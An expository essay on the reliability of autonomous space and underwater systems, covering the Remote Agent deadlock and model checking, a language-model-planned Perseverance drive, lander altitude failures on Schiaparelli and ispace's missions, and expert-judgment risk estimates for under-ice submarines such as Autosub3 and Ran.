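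JPL's announcement also cites about 3,000 earlier runs. By the rule for failure-free testing, that many clean runs would support a failure rate below about one in 1,000, but the program failed on its first run in space. A mismatch between the ground runs and the operating conditions is a more likely explanation than very bad luck, because the order in which processes run is highly sensitive to small differences, such as which other tasks the computer is running. More than 300 hours on JPL's flight testbed had not triggered the fault either, according to Havelund and colleagues.

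The programmers quickly wrote a repair, but the managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. They did approve a new six-hour trial, which the team had designed and tested overnight. They judged that the deadlock was unlikely to recur, partly because it had never occurred on the ground. That was weak evidence once it had occurred in flight, but six hours gave it less time to recur, and the team had prepared a procedure in case it did.

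The trial went ahead on Friday, and Remote Agent handled three more simulated faults. But a message about the engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, which then had a wrong estimate of the engine's state. The error turned out to be harmless, and the experiment met all its objectives. The designers had known that a lost message could cause such an error and that repeating the readings regularly would prevent it, but they had considered repeated readings beyond the scope of the experiment.

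### Finding the fault again

That same Friday, the Ames researchers obtained the executive's code and tried to find out whether model checking could have found the deadlock. They knew that the failure involved an exchange between a planner process and an executive process, but not where the fault was. One group read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed them to a second group without pointing out the suspected error. The second group built a model in Java and checked it with Java PathFinder, which translates Java into SPIN's language. By Sunday the tool had reported the deadlock.

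This showed that a model checker could find the fault quickly once somebody had narrowed the search. It is weaker evidence that a model checker would have found the fault before the flight, because the researchers knew there was a fault and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. Checking the whole executive without those clues would have taken far more work.

The 1997 check missed the fault because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. In addition, the researchers were evaluating the technique and did not have the staff to check all of Remote Agent.

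### What a machine proof covers

A proof by model checking applies only to the model. In 1997 the researchers simplified the code by hand without proving that every error would survive, so the model could have passed the check even if the real program had a fault. Simplification can also cause false alarms. The real program counted events without limit, which would have given the Java model infinitely many states, so the researchers made the model's counter return to zero after every three events. A process in such a model could miss exactly three events, see the same number as before and wrongly pause. The researchers later built a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "these two counts are equal", and used automated logic to ensure that the simpler program still covered everything the original could do.

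A proof also covers only the stated requirements. The executive could have met both of the 1997 requirements while carrying out a terrible plan. The proof is also limited to the component that somebody modelled, under the model's assumptions. Even a perfect check of the executive would not have predicted the lost message on Friday unless the model had included the possibility of losing messages.

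Bernard and colleagues concluded that their tests had concentrated too much on Remote Agent's models of the spacecraft and too little on the general code that used them. They recommended formal checking for that code, since later missions could reuse the code and share the cost of checking it.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof of a further limit. No single method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it and others don't. One such property is whether a program ever prints the word *abort*. Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that only adds two numbers and prints the total will never print *abort*. A practical checker can stop without an answer on programs that are too difficult, or it can accept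 only models with a finite number of states and examine every state, as SPIN does.

### If nobody had been watching

Without a ground team, Remote Agent would probably have remained stuck. The executive issued the commands, so neither a new plan nor a recommendation from Livingstone could have reached the engine. The ordinary fault-protection software could have shut Remote Agent down, but it did not do so in the nine or more hours between the missed engine shutdown and the command from the ground. All the equipment was working properly, so the software may have had nothing to react to.

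The engine would then probably have kept thrusting. The original six-day plan had included about four days of thrust, so a few extra hours were unlikely to damage the engine. The greater danger was to the probe's course and its July encounter with the asteroid. Some other safety limit might eventually have stopped the experiment, but perhaps too late to save the encounter. A very simple runtime monitor could have caught the problem by comparing the engine's planned stop time with the current time.

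### A language model plans a drive on Mars

The Perseverance rover on Mars received an on-board planner in late 2023 that has raised its scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

In December 2025, JPL had a language model on Earth plan two of the Perseverance rover's drives. The model was a version of Anthropic's Claude that could interpret images as well as text. It analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulders and sand ripples, and chose *waypoints* for the rover to follow. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

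Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands would work with its software. The simulation also predicted the rover's position and possible hazards along the route, but the hazard predictions depend on how closely the simulated ground matches Mars.

People reviewed the route, although JPL describes it as planned without human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says the rover's drivers made minor changes. They divided the route more finely at one narrow corridor, where ground-level pictures that the language model had not seen gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side. Anthropic has an interest in making the changes sound small, and two drives along corrected routes are little evidence of how safe the uncorrected ones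 would have been.

The rover still had to judge the ground between waypoints on its own. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the rover's navigation software builds a map from pairs of camera images and uses the shape of the ground to choose a safe path. This lets the rover steer around a rock that nobody noticed from orbit, but it cannot plan far ahead. Sand is harder to judge by shape than rock, because a smooth surface can be too soft to drive on. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

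## Moon and Mars landers that misjudged their own altitude

Unlike a rover, a lander cannot stop and wait for instructions, and its computer needs the altitude to decide when to release the parachute, fire the engines and shut them off. No single instrument gives a reliable altitude all the way down, so the computer combines several and must choose which readings to use. A European Mars lander crashed in 2016 and a Japanese Moon lander in 2023 because their software chose wrongly, in both cases treating a working instrument as probably faulty.

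### How a lander works out its altitude

The main instrument is an *inertial measurement unit*. Its gyroscopes measure how fast the craft is turning, and its accelerometers measure every push on it except gravity. The computer starts from a known position, speed and orientation and updates them by adding up these measurements, which is called *integration*. It adds each small turn to the orientation, then uses the orientation to find the direction of each push and update the speed and position.

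An accelerometer error of only 0.001 metres per second squared puts the altitude estimate off by 45 metres after five minutes and by about 6.5 kilometres after an hour.

Landers therefore also carry a radar or laser that measures the distance to the ground. If the beam points away from the vertical by an angle θ, the computer converts the distance with

altitude = range × cos θ

A radar range of 1,000 metres at 60 degrees from vertical gives an altitude of 500 metres. The angle comes from the gyroscopes, so the radar altitude is not fully independent of the inertial unit. Integration gives the height above a fixed reference level, while the radar beam gives the height above the ground below, which can change suddenly at a cliff.

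A program called a *navigation filter* combines the two, giving more weight to the one with the smaller expected error. Before it uses a reading, it usually tests whether the reading is believable:

r = |z − p| / √(σz² + σp²)

Here z is the measured altitude, p is the altitude predicted by integration, and σz and σp are their typical errors. The denominator is the expected spread between z and p. If r is above a threshold, often about 3, the filter rejects the reading.

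Suppose the prediction is 5,000 metres with a typical error of 75 metres, and the laser has a typical error of 100 metres. The expected spread is 125 metres. A reading of 5,250 metres gives r = 2, so the filter accepts it. A reading of 8,000 metres gives r = 24, so the filter rejects it. With a threshold of 3, it rejects anything more than 375 metres from the prediction. (These numbers are invented.)

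If the errors follow a bell curve, this threshold rejects about one good reading in 370, which does no harm because another soon follows. The test does much worse when the filter underestimates the error in its prediction. If the prediction is really 500 metres out, a perfect reading scores 4 and the filter discards it. The prediction stays wrong, so the filter will probably discard the next reading too. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* points out that a delay can also lead a filter to reject an accurate measurement when the craft is moving quickly.

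The test shows that the reading and the prediction disagree, but not which is wrong. The designers have to decide that in advance.

### Schiaparelli

ESA, the European Space Agency, built the Schiaparelli lander to practise landing on Mars before a larger mission. It had one inertial unit and one radar. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, summarised the official inquiry into its crash on 19 October 2016 and gave these times:

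| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:42:22 | The accelerometers detect the atmosphere |
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute |
| 14:46:03 | The front heat shield drops away |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar despite a failed check |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its rear cover and parachute |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
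| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |
| 14:48:05 | Planned landing time |

Schiaparelli's parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The jolt made the lander swing back and forth about two and a half times a second. For a moment it turned faster than one of its gyroscopes could measure. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, put the gyroscope's limit at about 187.5 degrees per second.

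When the inertial unit reached its measurement limit, or *saturated*, it raised a warning flag. For as long as the flag was up, the navigation software treated the lander as turning at the maximum rate. The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, which would have added less than 3 degrees to the estimated rotation. Aboudan and colleagues found that the saturation lasted about a second, long enough to add more than 180 degrees. Most of that rotation never happened, because the lander was swinging back and forth. The estimated orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

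The radar worked properly when it came on, but the software used the wrong orientation to convert its readings. It multiplied the measured distance by the cosine of 165 degrees, which is −0.97, so 4 kilometres became an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres.

The software checked the radar readings against the inertial unit's, and the check failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had planned only for a faulty radar, and had reasoned that the lander could not land without radar. So after the time limit, the software used the radar readings anyway, still combined with the wrong orientation.

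Everything that followed was a correct response to a false altitude. The software was supposed to release the parachute below a set height, and −3.9 kilometres was certainly below it. It was supposed to stop the thrusters when the lander had little energy left, which it calculated from altitude and speed:

energy per kilogram = gh + v²/2

Gravity on Mars (g) is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so at an altitude (h) of −3,900 metres, the first term, gh, is about −14,400 joules per kilogram. Even a speed (v) of 100 metres per second would add only 5,000. The total was far below the limit, so the software stopped the thrusters after three seconds, the shortest burn it allowed. The lander then fell for another 34 seconds.

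### Why the tests had not shown this

The engineers had simulated the descent many times with random variations in the conditions. But their model of the parachute left out how its open area pulses at supersonic speed, and Tolker-Nielsen reported that this alone could explain the violent swinging. After the crash, NASA ran its own, more detailed model, and a significant number of cases exceeded the gyroscope's limit.

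In one of the original simulations, the turning rate exceeded 150 degrees per second. This was a warning, but nobody investigated what slightly worse conditions might do. The engineers didn't treat gyroscope saturation as a danger because they didn't expect it to happen.

The hardware tests also did not reveal the problem. The test bench could not feed realistic motion into the inertial unit, and nobody tested the unit after delivery to see how it behaved at its limit. The main contractor had written its own simulation of the unit without the supplier confirming that it was correct. The project had also cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but that test would have been subsonic and would not have reproduced the swinging.

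The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. The poor parachute model and the one-sided check would then probably have gone unnoticed, and the engineers might have carried both into the next mission with more confidence.

### Hakuto-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander because the software rejected a correct laser altitude reading and then ignored the laser's later readings. ispace (2023) reported that the lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres at 00:40 Japanese time on 26 April 2023. It was due to land inside the Atlas crater at about 1:43.

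The laser and inertial altitude estimates agreed until the lander crossed the crater's rim, according to SpaceNews. The ground there dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the measured altitude jumped by the same amount. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and stopped using the laser. Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, said the software was deliberately designed to do this to protect against broken hardware.

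At the planned landing time, the lander was upright and descending at less than a metre per second, as intended. Its computed altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. At a metre per second, it would have needed about 83 minutes to land. It ran out of fuel long before then, and SpaceNews reported that it hit the ground at more than 100 metres per second.

The 3-kilometre drop can account for only part of the 5-kilometre error. Drift in the inertial estimate, which the laser was no longer correcting, may have added some of the rest, but ispace does not explain the difference in its summary.

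In the worked example above, a reading 3,000 metres from the prediction scored 24. The expected spread covers errors in the instruments but not the shape of the ground. Adding 3,000 metres to the spread for uncertain terrain would lower the score to about 1, and the filter would accept the reading. But with a threshold of 3, the filter would then also accept a reading from a broken laser that was wrong by 9 kilometres. A better solution is to give the computer a map of the route, so that it predicts the jump at the rim and can still reject jumps elsewhere.

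ispace had originally planned to land on Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, where the rejection rule would have been less likely to cause trouble. It changed the site after completing its main design review in February 2021, because it wanted the mission to be more useful to itself and its customers. ispace said it had run many landing simulations, but that these did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The American company Draper had developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

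### A faulty laser and featureless sand

A lander should not always rely on its range sensor, despite what these two accidents might suggest. The company's second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025, and ispace (2025) traced the crash to the laser hardware after ruling out the guidance software, the engines and the power supply. Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reported that the laser gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile from the ground. According to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*, contact ended at 193 metres with the lander descending at 42 metres per second, a speed at which it would reach the ground in less than five seconds.

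The company found no sign that it had mounted the laser at the wrong angle or that the lander had tilted abnormally. It thought the laser had probably deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as expected. Jatan.space (2025) reported that Resilience carried a different model of laser from the first lander because the manufacturer had discontinued the old one. The old laser's good performance in 2023 was therefore little evidence about the new one. *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2025) reported the company's statement that its software fixes from the first mission had worked, but better software could not make up for the missing distance measurements.

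NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which flew on Mars from 2021, estimated its speed by using a camera to follow stones and other features on the ground. Its designers had planned up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground. Its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, took it over steep, almost featureless ripples of sand. The camera probably worked but had too few features to follow.

That flight was short and reached 12 metres. The helicopter began descending after 19 seconds, and at about 20 seconds its navigation system could no longer find enough surface features to track, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). The investigators think the helicopter was most likely moving sideways too fast when it hit a slope, and that the sudden tilt snapped its rotor blades. They couldn't rule out wear or hidden damage from the previous flight.

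Unlike the landers' operators, Ingenuity's operators had a warning. SpaceNews reported that the helicopter's navigation began to struggle on flight 70. On flight 71 it made an emergency landing while moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for. The operators could not help during a flight, but they could study the data between flights. They flew the helicopter again partly to find out where it was.

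Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a run of successes would give the Ingenuity helicopter, after 71 flights, a 72 in 73 chance of surviving the next, or nearly 99%. That estimate uses only the helicopter's survival record, and most of those flights had been over ground with more visible features than the ground on the 72nd.

### What a craft can check about itself

A lander has the most difficulty checking its own altitude estimate when the altitude reading and the computer's prediction are both wrong. The computer is left with a false prediction if it rejects the reading, and adds another error if it accepts it. If both are wrong in the same way, they agree, and the test that compares them raises no alarm.

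Schiaparelli's inertial and radar altitudes both depended on the same false orientation. The error was so large that the two altitudes still disagreed, but a smaller error might have gone undetected. If the orientation had been wrong by 20 degrees, a radar distance of 4 kilometres would have given an altitude about 240 metres too low. The test in the worked example allows a difference of 375 metres, so it would have accepted that reading.

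A second inertial unit of the same model would probably not have helped, because the same swing would have saturated both. The radar could have helped, because it was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if it had been pointing at the sky. Tolker-Nielsen reported that the radar could also have measured the lander's tilt, and the inquiry board believed that the lander might still have landed safely if it had used the radar this way.

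The inquiry also recommended simple plausibility checks, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a fall from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within a second. Another check, comparing the altitude with the planned timetable, would have exposed Schiaparelli's error, because the lander computed an altitude below ground more than a minute before its planned landing.

The same checks might not have saved the first ispace lander. Its false altitude reached zero at about the planned time, so it would have passed the timetable check. A limit on sudden jumps would have made matters worse, because the jump at the crater rim was real. A second range sensor that worked differently could have confirmed the jump. The software could also have compared later laser readings with one another, because readings from a broken laser are unlikely to keep changing in step with the lander's motion. After the computed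 altitude reached zero, the lander kept descending without touching anything, and the software should have treated this as evidence that the altitude was wrong.

Schiaparelli's software detected the disagreement but had no safe way to respond to it. A check like this is useful only if the lander has a fallback, such as a mode that lands by radar alone.

Aboudan and colleagues reconstructed the descent from the limited data Schiaparelli transmitted. They replaced the saturated gyroscope readings with a more realistic swing, integrated the motion again and corrected it with the radar data. The result matched the recorded events and the crash site. This suggests that the sensors had provided much of the information needed for a correct altitude, though the researchers had months to work and already knew where the lander had crashed.

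Operators on Earth can sometimes correct a lander's error. A NASA (2020) bulletin on navigation filters recommended letting them override the test that rejects sensor readings. This might help near the Moon, where a signal takes little more than a second each way. The first ispace lander stayed in contact until it crashed, but operators would have had to realise before its fuel ran out that the rejected laser readings were right. On Mars, Schiaparelli hit the ground 42 seconds after its software started using the false altitude, before any signal could have reached Earth.

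## Submarines under ice and the estimate of their loss

An unmanned submarine beneath an Antarctic ice shelf can travel for a day or longer, which gives it far more time than a lander has, but nobody can reach it if something goes wrong. Scientists send these vehicles to map the ice from below and measure the warm seawater that melts it. With nobody on board, the main risk is losing an expensive vehicle and its data. There have been few such vehicles and few losses, so operators have had to rely heavily on expert opinion to estimate the risk.

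### Why a submarine under an ice shelf is on its own

An ice shelf is the floating edge of a continental ice sheet, typically about 180 metres thick where it meets the open sea, according to *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008). An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) in trouble in open water can surface, radio its position and wait for a ship, but under an ice shelf the ice would stop it from surfacing.

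Sound travels further than radio under water, but Autosub3, a British vehicle, could exchange data with its ship by sound over only about 500 metres. Beyond that, the crew couldn't order it to come back. Satellite navigation doesn't work under water, so the vehicle used sonar to measure its movement relative to the seabed or the ice, and added up these movements to estimate its position. Small errors in the measurements accumulate, as they do in a lander's inertial unit.

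Brito and colleagues put the chance of recovering a vehicle stranded under the ice at almost zero. A remotely operated robot might reach one within a few hundred metres of the ice edge. Further in, a team could drill through the ice with hot water, but this would be very expensive and the team would need to know exactly where to drill.

### The loss of Autosub2

Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost Autosub2 under the Fimbul ice shelf on 16 February 2005. According to Griffiths and Trembanis's *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, the vehicle was about 15 kilometres from the open sea, beneath 250 metres of ice. It had already completed one mission under the shelf. The centre's *The Story of Autosub* says that a beacon gave the team the vehicle's precise location, but they had no way to recover it.

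*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) concluded that a technical failure had caused the loss, but could not identify which one without the vehicle to examine. It considered a loss of power and an abort command equally likely. Aborting a mission normally brings the vehicle to the surface, which is a sensible fallback in open water but traps it under an ice shelf, so the fallback itself may have caused the loss.

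The inquiry also estimated where the original fault had come from. It gave a 52% probability to manufacture or assembly, 25% to maintenance, 14% to design, 7% to operations and 1% to external causes. These numbers are opinions that the inquiry's experts met and agreed on, rather than measured frequencies. Griffiths and Trembanis noted that this method can lead to groupthink.

The inquiry advised the Centre to pay particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring. It considered the engineering sound, but said that the lack of a formal procedure for assessing technical risk was a major management weakness.

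### What eight experts thought of 63 faults

By June 2008 the next vehicle, Autosub3, had travelled about 2,184 kilometres without a loss. Under the rule for failure-free tests, this record gives 95% confidence that its loss rate was below about one per 730 kilometres. The planned expedition to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica might take it 540 kilometres under the ice, so a vehicle that met this limit could still have a roughly even chance of being lost. The record also came entirely from open water.

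The record contained many faults, and a fault that is harmless in open water may be fatal under ice. Griffiths had previously judged alone which faults would be fatal, and critics objected that he was too close to the Autosub team. For the new assessment, Brito and colleagues recruited ten experts from outside the Centre. Eight of them estimated the probability of losing the vehicle in a given environment if a given fault occurred, and the final model used these estimates. They considered 63 faults in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf, and gave 1,863 estimates.

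The researchers combined the answers to each question with a weighted average:

p = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here p₁ is the first expert's probability and w₁ is its weight, which reflected how confident the expert was in that answer.

The experts disagreed widely. Brito and Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, list each expert's average over all the faults. The averages ranged from 7% to 39% for an ice shelf and from 0.2% to 7% for open water.

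Some of the disagreement arose because the experts imagined different situations. One fault had sent Autosub3 in the wrong direction. An expert gave this fault an 80% chance of causing a loss in open water because he assumed that the systems for tracking the vehicle and aborting its mission had failed too. Others assumed that those systems still worked. Some experts thought a vehicle drifting near a coast would wash up on a beach, where someone would find it, and others thought it would hit rocks or a ship.

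The researchers recommended that experts reconsider answers that seemed to rest on a misunderstanding. To preserve the remaining differences, they built one model from the answers of "optimists" and another from those of "pessimists". These labels are only approximate, because the researchers sorted the experts by how their answers were distributed rather than by their averages. For ice shelves, one pessimist's answers averaged 7%, while one optimist's averaged 20%. The optimists also gave one of the worst faults, in which a line from a recovery float jammed the propeller, a 98% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf, compared with the pessimists' 83%.

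### Turning faults into a survival curve

Medical researchers use a method called the *Kaplan-Meier estimator* to work out what share of patients survive for a given time, even when some leave the study early. Brito and Griffiths used distance instead of time. The ordinary method counts actual deaths, so for Autosub3, which had never been lost, it would have given a 100% chance of survival at every distance. They therefore replaced deaths with the experts' probabilities:

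S(r) = ∏ (1 − P(eᵢ) / nᵢ)

S(r) is the estimated probability of surviving for r kilometres, and ∏ multiplies the terms for all the faults that appeared within that distance. P(eᵢ) is the probability that fault i would lead to a loss. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* defines nᵢ as the number of events still at risk at the distance where the fault appeared. When there is at most one fault per mission, nᵢ is the number of missions that got that far without an earlier fault.

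Suppose a vehicle has completed five missions (all the numbers are invented):

| Distance | What happened | Still at risk | Multiply by | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | Fault with a 50% chance of causing a loss | 5 | 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9 | 90% |
| 20 km | Mission ended without a fault | 4 | 1 | 90% |
| 30 km | Fault with a 30% chance of causing a loss | 3 | 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9 | 81% |
| 60 km | Two missions ended without a fault | 2 | 1 | 81% |

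The estimated chance of surviving a 50-kilometre mission is 81%. The chance of surviving three such missions is 0.81³, or about 53%, so a modest risk per mission becomes a large one over an expedition.

The method covers only faults that have already appeared. Autosub3's faults had all occurred in open water, so the experts had to imagine what each would have led to under ice, and their list included no faults that only ice could cause.

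### The monitored distance

For the Pine Island expedition, the Centre's director set the highest acceptable risk of losing the vehicle for each of four possible plans. The procedure for setting this limit takes into account what the vehicle cost to buy and operate and what it would cost to replace. The first estimates were far above the limits:

| Plan | Accepted risk | Optimists' estimate | Pessimists' estimate | Monitored distance needed |
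|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 60 km runs under the ice shelf | 10% | 26% | 56% | 28 km |
| The same, with sea ice in front of the shelf | 17% | 40% | 81% | 33 km |
| Three further runs of 120 km under the shelf | 20% | 53% | 86% | 43 km |
| The same, with sea ice in front of the shelf | 23% | 64% | 96% | 48 km |

The researchers proposed that before each mission the vehicle cover a *monitored distance* in water where the crew could watch and recover it. This helps because many faults appeared early. On the optimists' curve, the chance of survival fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometres, but by only about 2 points in the next 70.

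The chance of reaching x kilometres for a vehicle that has already survived y kilometres is

S(x) / S(y)

With S(30) = 0.90 and S(100) = 0.88, a vehicle that survives the first 30 kilometres has about a 98% chance of surviving the remaining 70. If it covered all 100 kilometres under the ice, it would have a 12% chance of being lost. If it covered the first 30 where the crew could recover it, the chance of losing it during the remaining 70 would be about 2%. The initial run reduces losses because more of the faults happen where the crew can recover the vehicle, not because faults become less likely.

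The Kaplan-Meier curve falls in steps, so between two steps this calculation shows no benefit from extra monitoring. Brito and Griffiths therefore fitted a smooth *Weibull curve*:

S(r) = e^(−(r/a)ᵇ)

The constant a sets the distance scale, and b determines how the risk changes with distance. When b is less than 1, as it was for Autosub3, the risk per kilometre falls as the vehicle travels. This may be because faulty connections and assembly mistakes tend to show up soon after launch.

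The estimated risk equalled the accepted risk for every plan because the researchers chose the monitored distances in the table to meet those limits. The match is therefore not independent evidence that the plans were safe. The researchers also excluded the faults of a motor that engineers had redesigned, and assumed that the vehicle would complete ten short trial missions without a fault. Brito and Chang (2018) report in *On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* that the decision to go ahead relied on the optimists' model.

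At Autosub3's cruising speed of 1.7 metres per second, a monitored run of 28 kilometres takes about four and a half hours, and one of 48 kilometres takes almost eight. A monitored run also drains the battery and can only expose faults that appear in open water.

### Under Pine Island Glacier

Autosub3 completed eight missions at Pine Island in January 2009, two of them tests. Unusually, there was no sea ice in front of the glacier. The first three missions under the shelf went as planned, each covering 30 kilometres in and 30 back.

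On the fourth mission, the vehicle was supposed to travel 60 kilometres under the ice. After 55 kilometres its collision avoidance failed and it struck the ice, damaging its nose. It abandoned the mission and found its own way back to the meeting point in open water. A monitored run in the open sea would probably not have revealed this problem, because there is no ice overhead to avoid.

The same mission found a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed, which the planners had assumed was fairly flat. The scientists wanted two more missions to study it. Three of the Centre's own experts reassessed the risk and gave the collision a 58% chance of causing a loss. Brito and Griffiths added this to the model, which produced a Weibull curve with a = 3,055 kilometres and b = 0.5716. From this, they estimated a risk of loss of about 5% for each mission and 9% for the two together, after a monitored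 distance of 48 kilometres.

Those figures are probably too low. The published curve gives a 5% chance of loss only if the vehicle travels 100 kilometres in total, including the monitored 48, but the scientists wanted about 100 kilometres under the ice. For 48 kilometres of monitoring followed by 100 under the ice, the curve gives about 8% for each mission and 15% for the two together.

The director approved the missions, and Autosub3 returned from both after travelling a total of 510 kilometres under the shelf. Its survival is weak evidence of which experts were right, since a vehicle would survive 85% of the time if its risk of loss were 15%, and half the time if the risk were 50%.

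### Comparing the experts with Nereid's record

Brito and Chang later compared another set of expert forecasts with a record of 16 missions by Nereid Under Ice (Nereid-UI), a vehicle that can work either tethered by a thin optical fibre or on its own. Five experts met in 2012 to estimate its reliability. The vehicle had no operating history, so they estimated the probability of each of 113 possible failures from its design. Brito and Chang divided the experts into optimists and pessimists, then combined each group's estimates using a *fault tree*, a diagram of how component failures could disable the whole vehicle.

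The optimists' estimates gave a 55% chance of loss on a 20-hour mission under ice, and the pessimists' gave 91%. Nereid's dives were much shorter, so Brito and Chang converted these figures to five-hour missions by assuming a constant failure rate. The chance of success per mission was then 82% by the optimists' estimates and 55% by the pessimists'. The most likely number of successes in 16 missions was 13 by the optimists' estimates and 9 by the pessimists'.

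The crew launched and recovered Nereid on 15 of the 16 missions. Brito and Chang nonetheless concluded that the pessimists had been more accurate, and recommended using pessimistic estimates for early missions in extreme environments.

This conclusion rests on a mistake. Brito and Chang calculated that a vehicle with a 15 in 16 chance of success on each mission would have a 38% chance of exactly 15 successes in 16 missions. They then multiplied 38% by 16 and used the result, 6, as the actual number of successes in their statistical test. The actual number was 15, which is closer to the optimists' 13. The chance of at least 15 successes was about one in 1,000 at the pessimists' success rate and almost one in five at the optimists'.

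The 16 missions were easier than the ones the experts had considered. Most lasted less than five and a half hours, and four were half-hour tests of launching and recovering the vehicle. Over the roughly 55 hours of missions, the optimists' failure rate predicts about two failures and the pessimists' rate predicts six or seven. One mission failed, stopped by a software configuration error. This result fits the optimists' rate better, but it is poor evidence about the risk of long missions under ice.

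Some new vehicles have no fault records. For these, *A Fuzzy‐Based Risk Assessment Framework for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Under‐Ice Missions* (Loh, Brito and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method based on *fuzzy logic*, which can treat a risk as partly "high" and partly "medium". This makes vague opinions easier to use, but it doesn't make up for the missing experience.

### The loss of Ran

The University of Gothenburg's seven-metre submarine Ran disappeared under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica in late January 2024. (The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a research programme that used the vehicle, dates the loss to the first weekend of February, but *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024) already reported it in January.) When Ran failed to appear at its meeting point, the crew searched with acoustic instruments, a helicopter and drones,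 but found nothing.

Two years earlier, Ran had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres under the same ice shelf in 27 days, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. The researchers returned in 2024 to repeat the survey and completed one dive before losing Ran. Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, told the National Oceanography Centre (2024) that more than 40 earlier missions below ice had given the team confidence. Ran could spend over 24 hours on a mission without communication.

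Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a vehicle with 40 successful missions a 41 in 42 chance of surviving the next. The remaining risk of about 2.4% is small for one mission, but an operator who accepts it every time should expect to lose a vehicle about once in 42 missions. The loss of Ran is therefore not a sign that the team was reckless or that its estimate was wrong. Wåhlin said she had known it could happen and preferred that to letting the vehicle gather dust in a garage.

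Nobody knows why Ran failed to return. Any fault, collision or navigation error happened while the vehicle was out of contact, and its records are presumably still under the ice.

### Adjusting the estimate to the ice and the ship

The experts' estimates applied to particular conditions. For sea ice, they had to assume that ice 0.3 to 2 metres thick covered half the sea, and that the ship could break through two metres of ice. Asking them again for every other combination of conditions would take too long. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* proposes adjusting their answers for other conditions with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects in which a table of probabilities describes how each factor depends on its causes.

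The network uses the thickness and coverage of the ice to estimate how much it hampers the submarine and how much it hampers the ship. It then combines these estimates with the ship's icebreaking ability and the experts' original estimate for the fault to produce a new probability that the fault will lead to a loss. This probability goes into the Kaplan-Meier formula. The risk should approach that of open water when there is little ice, and that of an ice shelf when the ice is old and too thick for the ship to break.

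An expedition can enter an ice forecast into the network when planning and replace it with observations on arrival. In principle, a vehicle could do the same during a mission, but the network was designed as a planning tool for people, and a mistake in a single probability table can affect every result. To update its own risk estimate, a vehicle also needs to detect its faults and work out how much they matter in its current surroundings.

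### ReSonAte

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, developed a program that estimates the risk of an accident while a vehicle is operating. It uses readings from runtime monitors, known faults and the state of the surroundings to calculate how often an accident would happen if those conditions continued. They tested it on a simulated car and a simulated submarine.

ReSonAte uses *bow-tie diagrams*, which engineers draw before the vehicle goes into service. Each diagram has a loss of control, such as coming too close to an obstacle, in the middle. The threats that could cause it are on the left, and the accidents that could follow are on the right. *Barriers* between these events, such as steering around the obstacle or braking, can interrupt the sequence.

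For one threat and two barriers, the calculation is

accident rate = threat rate × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each barrier works in the current conditions. If several threats can cause the same loss of control, the program adds up their contributions. The probability of at least one accident in a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the accident rate.

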